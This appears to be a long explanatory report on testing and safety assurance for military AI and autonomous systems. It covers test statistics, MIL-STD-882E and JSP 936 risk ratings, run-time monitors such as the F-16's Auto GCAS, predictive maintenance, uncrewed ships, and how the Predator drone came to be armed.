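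Test records have to distinguish false alarms from missed targets. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene, for example by braking. It found that when records don't show the type of failure, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if they try to use the records cautiously.

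They also say such software can be hard to score, because if a car brakes and nothing happens, it may be unclear whether it needed to brake. Armed forces may have similar trouble scoring an autonomous weapon, because a strike can destroy the evidence of what the target was.

### When the test doesn't match real use

The formula assumes that testers draw their trials at random from the conditions in which soldiers will use the system, and that one result doesn't affect the next. A drone that films a parked tank for 100 seconds at 30 frames per second collects 3,000 pictures. These would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if they met both assumptions, but they all show one tank in one kind of light. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlations between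 failures can, in the worst case, make testers seriously overconfident.

Weather can distort the calculation as much. A recogniser might fail once in 10,000 trials on clear days and once in 10 in fog. If testers fly only on clear days, the recogniser has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 trials. But it would fail about once in 50 uses for a unit that spends a fifth of its time in fog.

This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) say in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI performance often drops rapidly outside the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would consider irrelevant. They describe a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe.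 Repeated adjustments could make it more accurate there and less accurate in the tropics, even though its training included the tropics. The example is hypothetical and doesn't show how much accuracy would fall.

Camouflage and deception are worse than weather because the enemy chooses them. If a pattern of netting fools the recogniser but appears on only one vehicle in 10,000, a random test will probably miss the weakness. An enemy who discovers it can put that netting on every vehicle, making the failure far more common than it was in testing.

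Testers can also fall behind an enemy's new equipment. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* reports that adversaries develop threats faster than the US develops flight-test targets and detailed threat models. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected a version of the missile defence test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests.

One response is to estimate the failure rate separately for each situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for machine-learning components. This would expose the problem with fog, but it requires far more data. Five kinds of weather, four landscapes and three times of day make 60 combinations. Testing each one to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 179,700 failure-free trials in total.

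### Choosing trials more carefully

Testers can't cover every combination of conditions thoroughly, but they can avoid wasting trials by running a designed experiment, in which they vary several conditions at once according to a plan. With 40 flights, they could use camouflage in half and fly half of each group at dusk. All 40 flights would provide information about both conditions, and the testers could see whether camouflage works better at dusk. But each combination would get only ten flights, and ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

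Testers use combinatorial coverage to find problems that appear only when certain conditions coincide. Four conditions with three settings each produce 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen trials can include every possible pair of settings. If dusk and fog together blind the sensor completely, one of the nine will reveal it. But if the failure also requires netting, the nine trials may miss it, because they include only a third of the possible three-way combinations. A failure that occurs only some of the time can go undetected even when a trial includes the right conditions.

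In adversarial testing, a team tries to make the system fail, for instance with decoys or altered markings. This is probably the best way to find a weakness that an enemy would exploit. But the team picks hard cases, so the share of its attacks that succeed isn't a good estimate of how often the system will fail in ordinary use. If the team finds nothing, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked the enemy's time and imagination.

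### Testing again after an update

After a software update, it is unclear how much of the old test record still counts. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles would be needed for a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the required claim in their strong-prior example. If the assessors are certain that the update made the car no more dangerous, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million.

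The last figure is larger than the original test's because the assessors had strong evidence that the old version met its design goal, but have only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. Developers who can show exactly what an update changed can therefore avoid a great deal of testing.

Salako and Muhammad explain that when a system is repaired after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the whole test record and assume the repair made no difference than to treat the system as new. In one of their examples, a program needs 4,602 successful trials in a row, or 9,229 trials in total if it fails once. If the program failed on trial 1,000 and developers restarted the count after the repair, they would have an easier test, because the program could pass after 5,602 trials in total instead of 9,229.

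The radar-hunting missile has a version of this problem. DOT&E says the missile's flight-test strategy hasn't caught up with planned hardware and software changes between production batches. Almost daily changes to the X-62A's AI pilots also limited the evidence from its flights.

The ethics essay *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that armed forces should repeat some tests when they move a system to a new operational environment. It also supports gradual deployment, in which the military expands, in small steps, what a system may do unsupervised, much as a hospital does with a junior doctor.

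This gives a statistical reason for adopting systems in stages, because early use can provide trials that no test programme could afford while limiting the harm from failures. But evidence of reliability builds slowly. If assessors begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 500 flights without a failure imply only about an even chance that the next 500 will also be free of failures. This estimate also assumes that the system keeps doing the same job, but the next stage is meant to give it a riskier one.

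## Hazard ratings, assurance cases and automatic limits

Few programmes can run enough trials to prove that every part of a weapon is reliable. Safety engineers therefore decide which functions need the most evidence, mainly by asking how much harm a mistake could do and whether anything could stop it in time.

### How the Pentagon rates software

US programmes use a standard known as MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers list the ways a system could cause an accident and sort them by severity:

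- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least a day of work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million
- Negligible: anything less

For hardware, they combine severity with probability. A part that could kill someone counts as a medium risk if the chance is below one in a million. Engineers can't do the same for software, because they have no historical data from which to estimate how often a particular function will fail. They rate how much control the software has instead, using five categories:

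1. Autonomous: the software controls dangerous hardware, and there is no assured way to step in before an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: someone or something else must complete the software's command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to prevent an accident.
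5. No safety impact.

These names are easy to confuse with the Pentagon's weapon categories. In the weapons directive, "semi-autonomous" means that an operator selects the target. Here it means that there is time to intervene, so a supervised weapon that picks its own targets would usually belong in category 2.

Severity and control together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work:

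| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers have confirmed the rating. At index 4, the programme only has to run tests aimed at safety. At index 3, those tests must be in-depth, and engineers must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

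A programme can skip some of this work if it records the gap as a risk. If the missing work belongs to index 1, the risk is "high", and the programme manager must either pay for the work or ask a more senior official to accept the risk. A representative of the future users must also agree. This makes it harder to hide missing evidence, though officials can still go ahead without it.

### One recogniser, two ratings

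Suppose the tank recogniser from the earlier examples sorts old photographs for a military archive. No dangerous hardware or safety decision depends on its labels, so it falls into category 5 and gets an index of 5. It needs no safety tests, even if half its labels are wrong.

Now suppose the same program, with its code unchanged, releases a weapon. A wrong label could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. If nothing can stop the shot, the control category and the index are both 1. Engineers must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.

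A supervised weapon, whose operator can stop an attack, would fall into category 2, which also gives an index of 1 for catastrophic accidents. Removing the supervisor therefore doesn't increase the safety work the standard requires, even though it moves the weapon from stage four to stage five. This is reasonable if you think an operator with a few seconds to react is a poor safeguard, but it means the index can't serve as the test for moving between those stages.

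A weapon that waits for an operator's approval might qualify for category 3, which lowers the index to 2, but that category requires redundant sources of information. An operator who sees only the recogniser's label and the picture it came from has no independent way to check the target.

The standard also ranks safety measures by how well they work. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by changes that reduce it, then engineered safety devices, then warnings. Training and procedures, such as an instruction to "double-check every target", come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could kill someone.

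### The missing rules for machine learning

The index determines what kind of work engineers do, but it doesn't set a failure rate or a number of trials. Two programmes could both complete "in-depth" testing with very different amounts of evidence.

Analysing the code is also much less useful for a neural network, because the network's behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. A reviewer could check every line and still not know why the network mistakes a bus for a tank.

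The Pentagon has known about this problem for years. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a presentation of his own views, Green (2023) noted that the standard had no guidance on machine learning. The Air Force had drafted a replacement, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking", but the draft's criticality matrix for AI was unfinished. Green also described a proposal by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, for 14 tasks covering an AI function's requirements, architecture, algorithm, code and testing. Developers would do more tasks when they needed more confidence in the function.

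In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They also reported that the Air Force would publish the revision, 882F, only if a Pentagon council approved it. The Pentagon had amended the standard once, in September 2023, as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm. In June 2026 a standards catalogue still listed that amended version, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current.

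### Who approves AI in Britain

Britain has written rules specifically for AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires a risk rating for each use of AI. The rating combines the likelihood of harm with its impact, and determines who must approve the project:

- Minor and moderate risks stay with the organisation responsible, such as the Army.
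- Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
- Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

The archive's recogniser would probably count as a minor risk. The version that releases a weapon could be referred up to a minister, and the directive singles out AI that applies force for "special attention".

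The rating has a weakness, however, because it measures the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. If a team assumes that operators will reject nearly every false alarm, a poor recogniser could get a low rating and a fairly junior official could approve it, even though tired operators might let most of the false alarms through. The toolkit for assessing these risks was not public in July 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for teams that build AI for the ministry, so outsiders couldn't check how strictly the ministry treats such assumptions.

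Projects must also define the conditions in which the AI may operate, show that it behaves safely outside them, and monitor it in use. If a system behaves unacceptably, its users must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it. The ministry admits that it can't yet meet all the requirements. The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point" and tells teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

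The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the first year. By then, each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer responsible for AI, according to the UK Defence Journal. These appointments are little evidence that projects meet the requirements. In a 2026 report listed by the research digest Pulse Augur, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow were still examining practical difficulties in applying the 2024 directive. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

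### Making the argument explicit

JSP 936 also requires teams to include the hazards of AI in a system's safety case. A safety case is a type of assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

For the tank recogniser, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to propose targets to an operator over open desert in daylight. The developers could support it with three smaller claims:

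- The recogniser wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 other vehicles in those conditions. The evidence is a set of test flights.
- Operators reject most of the remaining false alarms. The evidence is a trial with typical crews under time pressure.
- The system stops proposing targets at dusk or over a town. The evidence is a test of those limits.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. If the crews in the trial were well rested and knew that many alarms would be false, the second claim is weak, however good the test flights were. If a unit wants to use the recogniser in snow, the first claim no longer supports the case.

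A team can complete every task in MIL-STD-882E without explaining why the results are good enough. An assurance case requires that explanation. But the people who write the case usually want approval, and a persuasive argument can distract from missing evidence. JSP 936 recommends but doesn't require independent ethics assurance for large projects and those with significant ethical risks.

### How a run-time monitor works

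The third claim about the recogniser holds only if something enforces its limits. One option is a run-time monitor, a simple program that overrides a complex one when the complex one is about to break a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such methods, cites a 2021 industry standard for using them on aircraft.

Imagine that a neural network is flying an aircraft, and the monitor's only job is to keep it from hitting the ground. The monitor needs three things:

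- Inputs: the aircraft's position, speed and direction, and a map of the terrain.
- A switching rule: take control when the aircraft has just enough height left to recover.
- A fallback action: roll upright and pull up.

In a simplified version, the aircraft flies at speed *v* and dives at an angle γ. It takes *t* seconds to roll upright, then pulls up along a circular arc with acceleration *a*. The height it loses is:

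H = v t sin γ + (v² / a)(1 − cos γ)

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height in the one second it takes to roll, and another 134 metres while pulling up at 40 metres per second squared (about four times gravity). With a safety margin of 50 metres, the monitor should take over at 284 metres above the highest ground ahead.

If the monitor's switching rule and the fallback always work, the aircraft will miss the ground whatever the network does. Engineers can therefore concentrate on verifying a few equations and one manoeuvre, which is much easier than verifying a neural network. This makes the full analysis required at index 1 practical for the part that prevents the crash.

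This only works if the monitor gets accurate data and the network can't interfere with it. The engineers still have to check the sensors, the map and the computer. The monitor guards against only one hazard, so the network could still hit another aircraft or lose a fight.

An abrupt takeover isn't the only option. The project that flew automatic limits on the X-62A, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used control barrier functions, which restrict an aircraft more tightly as it approaches a limit. If *h* is the height above a minimum altitude, a simple rule is:

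dh/dt ≥ −kh

With *k* set to 0.2 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 metres per second when it is 500 metres above the minimum, but at only up to 20 metres per second when it is 100 metres above. The software can leave the pilot's command alone unless the command would break the rule, and then change it as little as possible.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. In this case, the complex and unpredictable part that the monitor overrides is the human pilot. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explained that Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a terrain database. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog, but it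 works without any action from the pilot, so it can save one who has passed out.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths.

Building it took a long time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* dates the development of the fielded upgrade to 2007. The wider effort had funding problems and changing support from government agencies. When funding ran out at one point, NASA's Mark Skoog got Sweden to support the work, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for government employees.

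By the autumn of 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If each pull-up were an independent trial, that record would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. The pull-ups weren't fully independent, because testers averaged 16 per flight.

That would be weak evidence for a system that must almost never fail, but it was more reassuring for Auto GCAS, because if the system fails to pull up, the pilot is usually no worse off than without it. An unnecessary pull-up is more worrying, because it could ruin an attack or cause a collision with another aircraft.

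Pilots feared these nuisance activations and didn't want to give up control. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a cautious system would constantly interrupt them. In the example above, raising the safety margin from 50 to 500 metres would make the monitor take over at 734 metres, during many normal attacks. A monitor can avoid this by waiting until the pilot has almost no time left to recover, but a late pull-up leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

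Operational testing ended in the summer of 2014, and the Air Force began installing the system that September. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it saved two pilots within four months. The first was making a steep strafing attack when the system took over at "the very last possible second". By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the system.

Before Auto GCAS entered service, supporters expected it to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the rest of the F-16's life, according to DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated count is already 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020. Even the lower total is impressive, though both depend on a judgement that the pilots would otherwise have crashed.

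The rescues seem to have won over pilots when test results had not. A Service to America Medals profile quotes an official who recalled that the first rescue "changed a lot of minds". The profile celebrates the system's developers, so it is weaker evidence of pilots' trust than a survey would be.

### Why targets are harder than terrain

Auto GCAS works because engineers can define its goal exactly. The aircraft must stay above the ground, and a map shows where the ground is. Its success doesn't show that a similar monitor could keep an autonomous weapon from attacking the wrong people. That goal is harder to define exactly, and people move and may try to fool the sensors.

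"Attack only lawful targets" has no such definition. A tank may be a legitimate target until its crew surrenders. An attack on it may also be unlawful if it would kill too many nearby civilians for the military advantage gained. No sensor directly measures surrender or whether civilian deaths would be excessive. A monitor that assessed them would need its own recogniser, and probably much more, so engineers would again have a complex program they don't know how to verify.

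Engineers have had some success with simpler perception problems. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites a design that aims to provide verifiable collision avoidance for self-driving cars when their obstacle detection fails. But a car only has to detect whether something is in its way, while a weapon has to identify what the object is, who is inside and what they are doing.

A monitor can still enforce simpler limits on a weapon. JSP 936 requires a way to limit an AI system's behaviour, and suggests restricting place, time or function. A drone might be allowed to fire no more than twice, within a 20-minute period, and only inside a square two kilometres wide. Engineers can verify all three rules, which together cap the damage from a bad recogniser. But the monitor would not stop the drone from attacking a bus that drove into the square during those 20 minutes.

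The same problem arises under MIL-STD-882E's optional guidance, which rates a software fault as high risk if no independent safeguard remains to prevent a deadly accident, serious if one remains, medium if two remain and low if three remain. The limits on place, time and number of shots would not prevent the first shot at the bus inside the square, but a designer might count them as three safeguards and rate the fault as low risk.

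The fallback is also less straightforward for a weapon. Pulling an aircraft up is nearly always better than letting it hit the ground. Holding fire is usually safest for bystanders, but if the weapon is defending a ship against a missile, the crew could die.

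## First uses without weapons

Armed forces usually start with supply, maintenance and surveillance because mistakes in these jobs tend to cost less. Suppose a program warns that a helicopter's gearbox is about to fail. Checking the gearbox makes financial sense if:

p × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *L* is the loss that a correct warning prevents, and *c* is the cost of the check. If an inspection costs $5,000 and a breakdown costs $200,000, inspections break even when 2.5% of the warnings are right. The imaginary tank recogniser's alarms on the road were correct about 27% of the time, which is well above that threshold but far too low for a weapon.

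Early use also produces data, since each flight adds sensor readings and each inspection shows whether a warning was right. Users learn when to trust the program. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers, lists "calibrated trust" among the things to test early, before design mistakes become expensive to fix.

### Permission to run

Software that neither controls a weapon nor recommends a target needs an authority to operate, which is an official's permission to run it on a military network. A good cybersecurity plan should be enough to obtain one, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, a guide for programme staff. Such software doesn't need the senior approval that the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons.

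This permission is about security. A maintenance program that reported every gearbox as healthy, even faulty ones, could get it if the software was secure against hackers. Programmes can also seek a continuous authority to operate, which uses automated security tests and constant monitoring to let developers release updates quickly.

Evidence that the software does its job comes from the acquisition rules. A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software acquisition pathway the preferred route for all software development in business and weapon programmes, according to AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), also known as Instruction 5000.87, describes how it works:

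1. The programme writes a statement of what users need, an agreement with those users, an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate.
2. A decision authority, normally the service's head of acquisition or a delegate, approves the plans. DOT&E has the final say on the test strategy if the programme is on its oversight list.
3. Within a year of first committing money, the programme puts a usable version into operation, after "appropriate operational test".
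4. It then releases new capabilities at least once a year, and users judge at least as often whether the software is worth the investment.

Software built into a weapon or other military hardware follows a slower version of the process, tied to the hardware's schedule, and also needs a plan for safety-critical risks.

The instruction sets deadlines for delivery but no minimum accuracy, and for some uses a year is too short to measure accuracy well. A fleet of 100 helicopters that each fly 300 hours a year, with gearboxes that fail on average once in 5,000 hours, would have about six failures in the first year. Even if the program predicted all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The developers could add records from before the program existed, if somebody kept the sensor data.

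The Pentagon wants to put software into use even faster. Department of Defense guidance on fitting network security into the pathway describes doing so within six months, and eventually within hours or days. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer issued another instruction to speed up mission software (Vance, 2026, *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software*). *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of current rules, still included Instruction 5000.87 that month.

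### Four kinds of test

Instruction 5000.89, the Department of Defense's general rules on testing, covers the software pathway and four other ways of acquiring equipment. The department wrote it in 2020, mostly with conventional software in mind. A separate manual (Department of Defense, 2024) sets out operational testing for software, including software acquired through non-standard routes.

For AI, the most specific advice comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced frameworks for four kinds of test. The gearbox program shows why a developer would need all of them:

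- Model tests check the program alone. Developers could run it on old sensor records that they kept out of its training and count the failures it predicts.
- Integration tests check it inside the larger system. A good model will give nonsense if the helicopter reports temperatures in Fahrenheit and the program expects Celsius.
- Human tests check the people who use it. Mechanics might ignore correct warnings because the screen doesn't tell them which part to inspect.
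- Operational tests check whether it helps a typical unit do its job. The program could predict failures perfectly and still not get more helicopters into the air, because the unit has no spare gearboxes.

The CDAO still offered the frameworks on its website in July 2026. But they are guidance, and a programme office can use them only if it knows they exist.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed two invented programmes through the planning rules. One was conventional software that works out fuel-efficient flight routes, and the other was an AI that recommends targets. The rules worked well for the route planner. For the AI, they gave clear directions on testing, but only when the CDAO's documents were included. They gave partial directions on data, cybersecurity, human oversight and software maintenance after release.

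One of the gaps is the lack of a rule for when to retrain an AI whose performance has declined. Lugo and Davis warn that without such a rule, a team might treat a major change to a model as a routine software update and skip the necessary checks.

A single analyst did the scoring, and neither programme was real, so the study can't show how often offices make these mistakes. But its findings probably apply to a lot of unarmed AI. The two programmes differed in purpose and in whether they learned from data, and most of the gaps came from the learning. A gearbox program learns from data too. If the helicopters move from Germany to a desert, sand may wear out the gearboxes in ways that the program's data doesn't cover.

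The pathway also doesn't cover everything. It is for custom software, while the Pentagon obtained GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial language models, through licences.

### Predictive maintenance

Mechanics traditionally replace a part when it breaks or when it reaches a set age, even if it still works. Predictive maintenance uses data such as vibration, temperature and metal particles in the oil to estimate how likely a part is to fail soon. The Pentagon calls its version "condition-based maintenance plus", and its current instruction on the subject dates from 2020.

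Suppose a fleet has 1,000 gearboxes, of which ten will fail in the next 50 flight hours. The program flags eight of the ten and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones (5%). Mechanics inspect 58 gearboxes, and only 14% of the warnings are correct. At the prices given above, the inspections cost $290,000 and prevent $1.6 million in losses.

The two gearboxes that the program missed are a bigger problem, since a gearbox failure in flight can kill everyone on board. If mechanics keep replacing gearboxes at the usual age, the program can only make flights safer. If the unit trusts the program enough to stop these replacements, it is relying on the same program for a riskier job, and each miss becomes more dangerous. Much of the saving would come from stopping them, so the temptation is strong.

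Success can also be hard to measure. When mechanics replace a flagged gearbox, it never fails in flight, so a correct warning and a false alarm look the same in the records. The only way to tell them apart is to dismantle the old gearbox and look for damage, which costs money and doesn't help the unit that sent it in.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the US services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and didn't consistently track its results. This is discouraging for the staged model because maintenance is about the easiest place to collect evidence. The military owns the parts, nobody is hiding them, and mechanics can take their time inspecting them. If the services don't reliably track results here, they are unlikely to do better with strikes, which can destroy the targets they would need to inspect.

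### Supply trucks and bomb-disposal robots

Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan made supply convoys very dangerous, which gave the US Army a strong reason to take drivers out of its trucks. In its "leader-follower" design, soldiers drive the first truck, and driverless trucks follow its route. The soldiers in front choose the road and decide what to do at a blocked bridge, so the software's task is much easier than it would be in a fully self-driving truck.

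The trucks carry no weapons, but one can kill a child who steps between two vehicles. The Pentagon's safety standard treats such a death like any other fatal accident. If nothing could stop the truck in time, its software would get an index of 1, the same as software that releases a weapon.

The software also has to take over everything else the driver did, such as smelling smoke or noticing a loose load. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this kind of problem, which arises when software replaces most or all of a system's human operators.

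To show with 95% confidence that driverless trucks have fewer than one serious accident per 100,000 miles, testers need about 300,000 miles without one. A convoy of three driverless trucks covers 300,000 truck-miles in 100,000 miles of road, but these are weaker evidence than 300,000 independent miles because the trucks run the same software through the same dust and are likely to fail together.

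Trucks that do well on a training range may not perform as well in war. A truck that loses contact with its leader can stop safely on a range, but stopping in an ambush leaves it stranded and blocks everyone behind it. An enemy could force a truck to stop by jamming the radio.

Bomb-disposal robots have a much longer record in combat. US forces used them widely in Iraq and Afghanistan. The case for them is that if something goes wrong, the bomb destroys a machine instead of a person. The enemy also tried to deceive them, which is rare for unarmed systems. Bomb-makers can plant decoys or hide a second device near the first.

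However, this record provides little evidence about AI, because a technician usually drives the robot by remote control, watches through its cameras and decides what is a bomb. The technician, not the robot, had to recognize the decoys. The record does show that the robots' tracks, arms and radios could survive rough use, and that soldiers would come to depend on the robots.

### Uncrewed ships

The US Navy's experiments with large uncrewed ships began with Sea Hunter, which DARPA developed to follow submarines. It is a slender vessel with two outriggers and has sailed from California to Hawaii and back. The Pentagon then converted commercial supply ships under its Overlord programme. These ships made long voyages mostly under autonomous control, including from the Gulf of Mexico to California, with people on board who could take over.

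Having those people aboard makes the voyages weaker evidence that a ship can run without a crew. A ship's engineers constantly change filters, tighten fittings and notice odd noises, so a test shows that the ship can do without them only if they leave the engines alone. Congress saw this problem and told the Navy to prove on land that the engines and generators could run for long periods without repair before moving ahead with a large uncrewed ship.

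The value of such a test depends on how many engines take part. Suppose one engine runs for 30 days without a fault. If faults occur at a constant rate, an engine that breaks down every ten days on average has a 5% chance of doing this:

e^(−30/10) ≈ 0.05

So the test rules out only engines that average less than ten days between breakdowns. Showing an average of at least 90 days would take about 270 days of faultless running, which nine engines could complete in a month. That much testing is realistic, unlike the amount needed for rare software failures. The requirement was sensible because an engine failure in mid-ocean would end the mission however good the software was.

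Reuters reported two accidents involving smaller uncrewed boats and attributed them to a mixture of software faults and human error. During a Navy test off California, one uncrewed boat stalled and another hit it. In a separate incident, an uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain ended up in the water.

These accidents happened with no enemy present. The tests exposed problems, which is a reason to keep testing without weapons. The accidents also show that problems can appear when several boats operate together, even if each has a good record alone. Similarly, testing a truck and its lead vehicle separately wouldn't reveal how a whole convoy behaves.

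### What carries over to armed use

A long record at sea is good evidence that a ship's engines, steering and navigation work. If the Navy later puts missiles on the same ship, most of this evidence remains useful, although the extra weight and power demand would require some new tests. In an assurance case, the record would support the claim that the ship can reach where it is supposed to fight.

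A ship's record of avoiding collisions would not show what it can safely attack. To avoid a collision, the software only has to detect that another vessel is in its path, and it can steer around a fishing boat and a patrol boat the same way. A ship may safely pass 10,000 fishing boats without ever being tested on whether it can tell one from a warship.

In peacetime, other ships also try to be seen. Merchant vessels broadcast their positions by radio and mostly follow the same rules of the road. In a war, an enemy could broadcast false positions, jam satellite navigation or disguise a warship as a freighter. A clean record in cooperative traffic doesn't show how the software would perform under those conditions.

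Users' experience has the same limits. Mechanics who have worked with a program for a year know how often its gearbox warnings are wrong. If the same company supplies a target recogniser with a similar screen, they may trust the recogniser just as much, although nothing they have learned applies to it.

The line between unarmed and armed AI can be hard to draw. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) separate AI for logistics and other support from AI for military operations, which raises specific concerns under international law. They count surveillance as part of operations, though a surveillance drone may be unarmed. They also note that predictive maintenance and autonomous navigation can be components of a weapon system.

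How people use a machine's output is a better guide to the risk than whether the machine is armed. Suppose a drone's recognition software wrongly labels a farmer's lorry as a military truck and the label goes into a database. The lorry parks at the same house every night, so after a month the database lists 30 sightings of a military truck there. An analyst treats this repeated mistake as 30 separate pieces of evidence and marks the house as a supply depot. Later, a planner looking for depots to bomb finds the house on the map.

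The recogniser never recommended a target, and each person did a reasonable job with the information available. The Pentagon's weapons directive doesn't cover a camera drone, and the safety engineers might have given the recogniser a low rating if they assumed that units would only use its labels to count traffic. The planner would need to know that software identified the depot on the map and could be wrong, but that information is lost if the database stores the label without the picture or the error rate. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting AI, began with a similar task, labelling objects in drone video.

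## How unarmed machines were given weapons, and when militaries drew back

The US military flew the Predator as a surveillance drone for about six years before firing a missile from it in combat. Its history is unusually well documented and shows that the decision to arm a machine can depend very little on test results.

### From camera to missile

The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that a crew flies from a ground station. US forces used it for surveillance over Bosnia from 1995. During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO officers could see Serbian tanks on its live video but struggled to describe their locations to pilots over the radio.

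Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011) says the Air Force gave Big Safari, its rapid-acquisition office, three weeks to add a laser designator to the Predator drone. The designator marks a target with a laser spot that a guided bomb can follow. In a test in May, three of four bombs hit the targets the drone had marked. Whittle says a Predator marked one building for a real air strike on 2 June, the day before Serbia accepted peace terms, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) says the war ended before the drones could designate any targets.

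Air Combat Command, which was responsible for the Predators, then took the lasers off and stored them because they weren't an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser during the war, was furious when he took over the command in early 2000 and found out. That June he told Big Safari to plan how to arm the drone with the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile. The Hellfire weighed 100 pounds, light enough for the Predator's wings, and factories had already built thousands.

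The White House was also looking for Osama bin Laden, whose group had bombed two US embassies in 1998. An unarmed Predator apparently filmed him in Afghanistan on 28 September 2000, but no submarine was in position to fire a cruise missile. A drone with its own missiles would not have to wait for a submarine.

Congressional leaders had to agree to the new use of money, and a Pentagon committee had to decide whether an armed Predator drone counted as a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banned. These two approvals held up the work, though neither concerned the drone's reliability. Engineers couldn't attach a missile to a complete aircraft until the committee decided, so they took the wings off a Predator, propped them on sawhorses and wired a test missile to the flight computer. The committee approved the project in December 2000.

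The tests followed a sensible sequence. On 23 January 2001 the team fired a Hellfire without a warhead from a Predator chained to a concrete pad. They fired another without a warhead in flight on 16 February and a live one on 21 February, then worked up to an altitude of 15,000 feet in May. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 12 direct hits on old tanks from 16 shots. Three of the four misses landed just behind the tank, and the other missed by miles. With so few shots, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 48%.

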